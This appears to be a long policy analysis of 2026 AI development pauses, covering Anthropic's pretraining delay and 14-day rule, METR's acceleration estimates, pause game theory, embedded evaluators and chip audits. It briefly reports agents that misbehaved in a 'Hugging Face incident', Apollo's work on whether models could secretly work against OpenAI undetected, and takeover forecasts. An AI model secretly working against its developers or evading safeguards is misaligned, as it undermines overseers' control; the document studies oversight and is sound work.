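Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, and no accident prompted it. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had raised the standard of security and alignment it required before training its next generation of models, and did not yet meet it. Anthropic therefore put off pretraining by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

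Anthropic had earlier told investors, in its 26 October filing to list its shares, that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The company used the time partly to move staff. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were now joining them, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If 100 people work there for six weeks, they add 600 person-weeks to that work and leave their old teams with fewer people to make models more capable. Moving them may slow the company more than delaying the run does, particularly if they stay after January.

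Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, though Amodei said it was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The company is also replacing outside software with its own versions, which Claude helps write, and moving more research into restricted computing clusters. For alignment, it is improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

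Six weeks of this work would be worth more before the training run than after it. If Anthropic finishes the restricted clusters first, the new model's weights will never sit on the less secure ones. If it improves the pretraining data first, it will not have to train out problems that the old data would have caused.

Anthropic decides when the delay ends, and it has published no test or score that its security and alignment must meet first. Outsiders also have few ways to check the dates.

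### What carries on in the meantime

A six-week delay to one training run does not stop most of a developer's other work. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work all continued during OpenAI's August halt. Engineers usually find better algorithms through such small runs, and the large run can use any they have found by the time it begins.

Chips set aside for pretraining can also do other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on RL, as it might have done anyway. There is no public evidence of this, but OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 shows that a company can get far without improving its base models much.

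AI models can also take over part of the research. Pachocki says they have already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and he thinks they could produce a large number of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A delay that stops one large training run but lets AI models keep looking for better training methods would do little to slow those advances.

Data-centre construction also continues, because builders' schedules span years. Rivals keep training too. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In November, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

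### From 42 days to two or three

The time a company loses depends on how much of its normal progress continues during the delay:

days lost = length of the delay × (1 − share of normal progress kept)

If Anthropic keeps 80% of its normal progress for 42 days, it loses 42 × 0.2 = 8.4 days of progress. The 80% is an illustration, not an estimate of what Anthropic kept. The company would lose 21 days at 50%, and the full 42 only if all progress stopped.

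The AI Futures Project used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the real effect. It projected that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days across its simulations. The simple formula gives the same delay for a company that keeps 93 to 95% of its normal progress.

The estimated delay depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, so the later run benefits from better algorithms developed in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The delay could be longer because a base model that arrives six weeks late also starts helping with research six weeks late. Transferring more than 100 people to safety work would slow progress further if they would otherwise have made models more capable.

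The same model predicts a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day rule on using new AI models for research, if the company keeps following the rule as AI takes over the research.

Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a 90-day lead, a 42-day delay is nearly half of that lead, while an 8-day delay is less than a tenth. Both ways of counting can be right. Anthropic's next base model will probably appear about six weeks later than planned, which matters to its customers and investors. But the date when some AI model becomes dangerous depends on all of the company's research and on its rivals' research, so the pause delays that date much less.

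### The overhang objection

One long-standing objection to pausing training is that chips, algorithms and skill keep accumulating during the pause, and developers use them all at once when it ends. People who study AI call this unused potential an overhang. If the objection is right, a pause replaces a series of small advances with one large jump, which gives society and safety researchers less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

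In the illustration above, a company that keeps 80% of its progress during a 42-day delay loses 8 days and stores up to 34 days of progress for its next model. The more research continues during a pause, the less time the pause gains and the bigger the jump when it ends. A narrow training pause therefore gains little time and leads to a large jump.

A jump of 34 days is still small, since it would leave the company about eight days behind where it would have been without the pause. The objection is stronger against long pauses. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, again only as an illustration, then after a two-year pause a developer could start a run four times as large, with two years of better algorithms. People might also be afraid to end the pause because they could see the jump coming.

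The simplest reply is that a pause can also cover the things that would otherwise accumulate. A cap on research computing slows the discovery of better algorithms, so developers have fewer advances to apply when the pause ends. A developer can also restart gradually, as OpenAI did in August when it resumed smaller runs before the largest one. Under an agreement with Pachocki's successive limits, developers would have to proceed gradually, stopping before each further step to show that they could monitor their models.

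Another reply is that safety work accumulates too. Researchers in 2026 can study much stronger models than researchers could in 2023, and those models can help them. If a pause leads to secure data centres and a reliable way to monitor models, a jump in capability afterwards may be less dangerous than slower progress without those safeguards. This depends on how companies use the time. Steven Adler told Nolan in September that they needed to use it for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to him to be missing.

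The replies are strongest for a pause that covers research as well as large training runs and that ends in stages. Neither company's pause in 2026 was that broad, but both were short enough that the overhang was probably small.

### Whether to stop altogether

A broader pause would gain more time. Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, went further in November, calling for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thinks AI models could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace.

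Amodei wants to slow down too, but he considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is mainly an argument against stopping alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with invented odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. This calculation doesn't apply if everyone stops.

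Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

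Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If he is right about the risks, that lead may give the US enough time for a careful slowdown. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than a 12-month lead would allow. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, while Amodei rarely mentions international coordination.

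The length of the American lead over China also limits how long the United States could pause alone. If American research stopped completely and Chinese developers advanced as fast as American ones would have, they would catch up in 6 to 12 months, which would be the time available for negotiations. In practice Chinese developers might be slower, since they have fewer advanced chips and have learned partly from American models. Mowshowitz thinks the United States could manage the risk from China during a pause and doubts that this risk is a very strong objection to pausing.

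The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to catch cheating, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The article compares the plan to a fairy tale because it depends on leaders setting aside politics and greed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has also proposed an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

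Keeping existing models in use partly answers Amodei's point about benefits. Semafor's columnist argues that even if frontier development stopped, today's models could support years of innovation and economic growth once there were enough data centres to run them. But developers could later use those data centres to train new models, so such a pause would need strict limits on how they restart.

Fist and colleagues are between the two camps. They would prepare now for a slowdown in the riskiest automated research, but they are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm that badly designed regulation could do.

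Amodei's position on a joint pause remains unclear. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. If so, he and Lifland disagree mainly about whether China can be brought to agree. If not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in the essay.

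## Keeping a new model out of AI research for a fixed time

A company that neither releases a finished model nor starts a new large training run can still speed up its AI development, because its staff can use the finished model to develop the next one. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had ended between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that these models were behind much of the company's recent acceleration. A waiting period directly restricts this use.

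### From one model to the next

The loop begins when a developer finishes training a model and approves it for internal use. Researchers give the model part of their work, such as writing code, monitoring training runs and analysing experiments. With its help, they find more improvements in a month than they used to. Some of these are "compute multipliers", changes to algorithms that produce the same ability with less computing power. Engineers then build the improvements into the next model, either in a new pretraining run or through more RL on an existing base. If the next model is better at research, the following round goes faster. A waiting period interrupts the loop just before researchers start using the new model.

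People still do much of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents finished on their own 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models help with mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks any company that did this would be acting dangerously, and he wants the cutoff for a waiting period to fall somewhere between the two ends.

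A fixed wait limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year. The maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90 days, however good the models become. These limits matter little while training and experiments take months, but they would matter a great deal if models could design and train their successors in a week. Even then, one generation could be a large advance on the last, because the wait limits only the number of generations.

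### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

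The main measure in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

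METR's overall estimate of a doubling (range 1.3 to 3) is the judgement of most of the project's staff. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the central estimates mean that Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

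Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. The figure is two and a half times if algorithms mattered more than compute to begin with. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

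Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

so with the same amount of experiment compute, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already found the easier improvements. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

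If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but she considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the gains do compound, a waiting period would matter more than it does now, because each new model would speed up research more.

### Criticisms of the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In uncutnews.ch's translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public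 has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's public account had not been a good substitute for the redacted details. METR compared the company's August risk report with private data and found that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report.

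The index may also exaggerate the progress that matters, because it favours tasks that a computer can easily mark, and AI models improve fastest at those. METR acknowledges this caveat. It also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly against forecasts built on benchmarks. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no Anthropic data, so he does not refute METR's figure, but his argument gives a reason to doubt that a doubling on the index means a doubling in useful research.

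Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure is close to Cotra's, but METR gives it little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups differ from the speed-up of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions.

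The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this means each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and AI models can write more code than a task needs.

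METR's guess may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has at times understated how much more useful a model was in practice. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one possible bottleneck. AI can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but good training data for messier work is harder to produce.

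Several kinds of evidence suggest, as METR found, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The size of the speedup is less certain, because none of the public evidence can distinguish a factor of 1.3 from a factor of 3.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Anthropic announced its 14-day rule less than four weeks after METR's report. The rule covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Security and alignment work is exempt, which gives researchers a short period to use the newest model for safety work before it is used to improve capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full.

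Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's argument that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Amodei suggests a much longer wait in his proposed law, which is one part of a wider set of principles. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

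If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for 14/90, or about 16%, of each cycle. A 60-day wait keeps it out for about 67%. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available for that research only when its successor was finished.

The developer loses much less research than those percentages suggest, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose Anthropic works at 2 times its old pace with its newest model, as METR estimates, and, purely for illustration, at 1.8 times with the previous one. Anthropic then keeps 1.8/2, or 90%, of its normal progress during the wait and loses 10%. The last row of the table shows the loss if researchers had no AI during the wait and fell back to 1.2 times the old pace.

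| In each 90-day cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cycle without the newest model | 16% | 67% |
| Progress lost if researchers use the previous model | 1.4 days | 6 days |
| Progress lost if researchers use no AI | 5.6 days | 24 days |

The last row is a rough upper limit on how much time Anthropic could lose to a waiting period today, and it depends on METR's uncertain estimate. If AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, a 60-day wait would lose at most about 11 days at an overall speed-up of 1.3, and 32 days at a speed-up of 3. The loss would grow as models took over more of the research and each new model improved more on the one before.

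A fixed wait gets stricter as development speeds up, and Anthropic may already be finishing models more often than every 90 days. The three that METR identified appeared roughly one to two months apart. If the interval were 45 days, a 14-day wait would cover 31% of each cycle. A 60-day wait would last longer than the cycle, so capabilities researchers would never have the newest model.

Lifland and his colleagues used their computer model to estimate the effect over several years. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians from wide distributions.

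The 14-day rule gains more time than the six-week pretraining delay because it applies to every new model, while the delay happens only once. Lifland considers the 14 days useful, partly as practice, but wants a longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, when only stopping would be safe. He writes that the new rule is more like slowing to 85. He supposes that self-improvement, once under way, might need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one, which it would not.

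His criticism is fair if people need years to learn how to control such systems. Amodei presents the 14 days only as a small first step, and the rule at least makes Anthropic work out how to keep a model away from some of its own researchers.

### What counts as safety work

Anthropic's rule depends on the aim of the research, and many projects have more than one aim. For example, the company is improving its RL environments for alignment reasons, but a model that cannot cheat in its environment also learns to do the task properly, which makes it more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

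The exemption can speed up capability research even when everyone classifies the work honestly. If the new model takes over work from the security team, the company can move some of that team's engineers to other projects. The exemption may also cover a large amount of work. At OpenAI, which has not adopted the rule, recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September.

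Anthropic classifies its own projects, though embedded evaluators could check its decisions. It could make their job easier by publishing a list of exempt projects before each model is ready, or by holding back results that would also improve capabilities until the wait ends. These steps would make it harder for a company to relabel a promising project halfway through, though hard cases would remain.

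### When a model is finished

The 14 days begin after training, but training has no obvious end. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model, and the rule, read literally, lets researchers use it while training continues. A developer could also keep adding small amounts of RL and never declare the model finished.

The start date also affects how much delay the rule adds. Suppose a company normally spends ten days on safety checks before letting staff use a new model. The 14-day wait adds only four days if it starts when training ends, but all 14 if it starts when the company approves the model for internal use.

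A better rule would cover any version of a model, including checkpoints, from the moment it became more capable than the models already in use. The company would have to test its checkpoints regularly, with tests good enough to detect when one surpassed those models.

### Models that are only slightly better

Anthropic's rule covers every model that advances the frontier, so even a small improvement should trigger it. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". That avoids a two-month wait after every minor update, but someone has to decide what counts as significant. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, so a rule that covered fewer models would produce smaller delays.

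A developer could also get around the threshold with a series of small updates. If a wait applies only when a model scores at least five points higher on some index than the model before it, five updates of four points each would add 20 points without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that was subject to a wait. The second update would then be eight points ahead and would trigger the rule.

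It is also unclear whether Anthropic's rule refers to the industry's frontier or the company's own. If it refers to the industry's, the rule would not apply to Anthropic's best model yet when a rival already had a stronger one, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to hurry. Comparing each model with Anthropic's own earlier ones would avoid this.

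## Why a developer would keep or break its own pause

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a promise, and so were most of the other pauses of 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could force either company to keep its promises. A company can sincerely promise in November not to start training until January, then find in December that it would gain by starting early. How far others should rely on the promise depends on how much the company would gain by breaking it and how soon anyone would notice.

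### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Even if making a promise was the best choice, breaking it can later become the best choice. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants no houses there announces that it will never build dams to protect the area. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them, even though its aims haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. People foresee this, so they build there anyway.

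An AI developer is in a similar position. By announcing a pause, it can reassure regulators and staff, and perhaps persuade rivals to slow down. If they do, it can take the lead by resuming in secret. If they don't, it falls behind, which also gives it a reason to resume. Rivals who expect this have little reason to slow down.

A developer can end a pause early without breaching it if its engineers finish the safety work ahead of schedule. Outsiders can tell whether an early end is a breach only if they can check the condition for ending the pause. Anthropic set no checkable condition for its training delay, so it can say it met its own standard whenever it starts training.

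### Paying now or paying later

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) examines the related problem of how a government can convince others that it would fight. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, such as by making a public threat that its leader could not abandon without losing support at home. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

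Sunk costs show others how much a company cares, but they do not change what is best for it later. A penalty for breaking a promise does change that, so it can create a credible commitment, which is a promise others can rely on because the company would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

Anthropic's hold on Mythos is the clearest example of a sunk cost in 2026. Amodei said that the company had planned to release the model in February but took four more months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In an October post on X, he estimated that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. The company cannot recover the sales it lost that spring, but its staff could use an early version of the model from late February, so the hold hurt its research much less than its sales.

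Anthropic has done less to bind itself. The main penalty for a breach would be the loss of its reputation, which matters in hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Employees who joined for that reason might also leave if Anthropic dropped the practice.

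Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He points out that Anthropic's strategy of leading on safety while staying at the front of the field encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

Investors have little power to make Anthropic keep or break a pause. The founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors therefore cannot outvote them on such matters, either to speed up training or to enforce a promised pause. A separate trust elects most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

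### A pause between two rivals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if both hold back. Both race if they face this choice only once, but if they face it repeatedly, each may hold back for fear of how the other will respond later.

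Suppose two developers agree to pause. Each gets R per period while both pause and P per period while both race. If one secretly resumes, it gets T per period until the other notices, after which both race and get P. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The payoffs can include safety as well as money. Each developer values a payoff one period later at a fraction d of the same payoff now.

A developer that keeps the pause forever earns:

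R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

If noticing takes k periods, a developer that breaks the pause earns T for k periods and P after that:

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d)

Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it when:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side shrinks as the lag k grows, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive. If T = 10, R = 6, P = 3 and d = 0.9, the right side is 4/7, or about 0.571. The pause then holds with a lag of five periods, where the left side is 0.590, but fails with a lag of six, where it is 0.531.

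| Periods before the rival notices | Total value of breaking the pause | Total value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 60 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 60 |
| 5 | 58.7 | 60 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but in general the lag makes a release pause easier to sustain than a training pause. If a developer breaks a release pause, customers and rivals know within hours. Training is much harder to see. METR's November report revealed that an unreleased Anthropic model had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express. A rival relying on that report would have found out at least three months after the training ended, and even longer after it began.

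A release pause is easier to sustain than a training pause, but it lets research continue inside the company. A breach is also obvious only if everyone agrees which releases the pause forbids. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed its hold on new frontier models. If it released a slightly better Fable during the hold, people could disagree about whether that was a new model or an update.

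A short pause may be over by the time a rival notices a breach. If a pause lasts six weeks and a rival needs six weeks to notice a breach, the rival can respond only by refusing to join the next pause. A developer therefore has more reason to keep a short pause if it expects to need its rivals' cooperation again.

### More rivals, a decisive lead and reputation

The model has only two players, while the actual competition includes Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers. If one developer breaks a joint pause and the others respond by racing, the companies that kept the pause lose its benefits too. A strong rival that never joined also makes pausing less rewarding for those that did. If this lowers R from 6 to 5 in the example, the pause fails at a lag of four periods instead of six.

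The model also assumes that a developer that cheats loses its advantage once its rival notices, which may be wrong if AI takes over AI research. A developer with a few months' head start might use its models to improve so quickly that nobody could catch up. It would keep its advantage after the rival found out, so the threat to resume racing would not deter it. Even without a decisive lead, faster research makes cheating more tempting. If the extra payoff from cheating doubled from 4 to 8 per period, the pause would survive a lag of at most three periods. Pauses could therefore become harder to sustain as the need for them grew.

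Concern for reputation makes a developer more likely to keep its pause. Suppose that a developer that breaks its pause also loses staff and public trust worth 5.3 units when its rival notices, slightly less than it would earn from one period of joint pausing. The pause would then hold at a detection lag of six periods. A modest penalty can be enough when the gain from breaking the pause is small, but it would not deter a company that expected a permanent lead.

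### What Anthropic told investors

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see the new one either. The best public evidence that the company delayed training is its share prospectus. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it delayed the run to better protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

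Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its prospectus, so even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the prospectus described a delay the company had already chosen and did not bind the company to continue it.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, US securities-fraud rules also apply to what its chief executive tells investors about training dates, but they are a weak way to enforce a pause. Investors who sue generally have to show that a false statement cost them money, which is easier when a company has hidden bad news. News that Anthropic had secretly started training early might raise the share price instead.

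OpenAI has no listed shares and plans to wait until 2027 to sell any, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Outsiders therefore had no prospectus to check its August halt against.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not its rivals did.

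Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

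METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are less restrictive than the companies first wanted. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

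METR's staff could probably find out whether a pretraining run had started. Publishing the evidence might be harder, because Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. However, Anthropic has let METR publish training dates at least once. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving gave the months in which unreleased models finished training. That study was separate from the embedded programme, as an Anthropic co-founder said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat.

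The waiting period is harder to check than a start date because an evaluator would need to know which research jobs used the new model during the 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say anyone will log these jobs or publish the log.

An evaluator also needs to be able to report a breach without fear of losing income. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL. Accenture has more income at stake. Its AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic will pay for that work, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with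 the developers they assess. METR has no such business with Anthropic, but it still depends on the company for access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's 16 November agreements are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe what each organisation will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
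|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
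| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. The November terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

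Under Apollo's publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had broken a pause, Apollo could warn the public but might not be able to publish the claim itself.

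OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. All three said the new terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

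Some of the access would still help with checking a pause. METR will be able to examine saved checkpoints and monitoring records from the largest RL run, so it will probably learn when that run took place. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

Assessors also need enough time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said those agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Checking whether a training run has begun should be much easier than working out why thousands of agents misbehaved.

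### Checking the chips

An auditor could also verify a training pause by checking how the developer is using its chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips and needs 200,000 of them for 60 days to pretrain its next model. If the auditor can account for 95% of the chips at all times, the developer has at most 50,000 left for a secret run, which would take at least 240 days instead of 60. The auditor can do this calculation without seeing the model's architecture.

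Yonadav Shavit proposed a more technical version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the records. They would also need to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train on hidden ones.

Cloud companies already have some of the necessary information, because they can measure how heavily a customer uses their chips. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. But Google and Amazon are not neutral inspectors, because they own shares in Anthropic and sell access to its models, and Google also competes with it.

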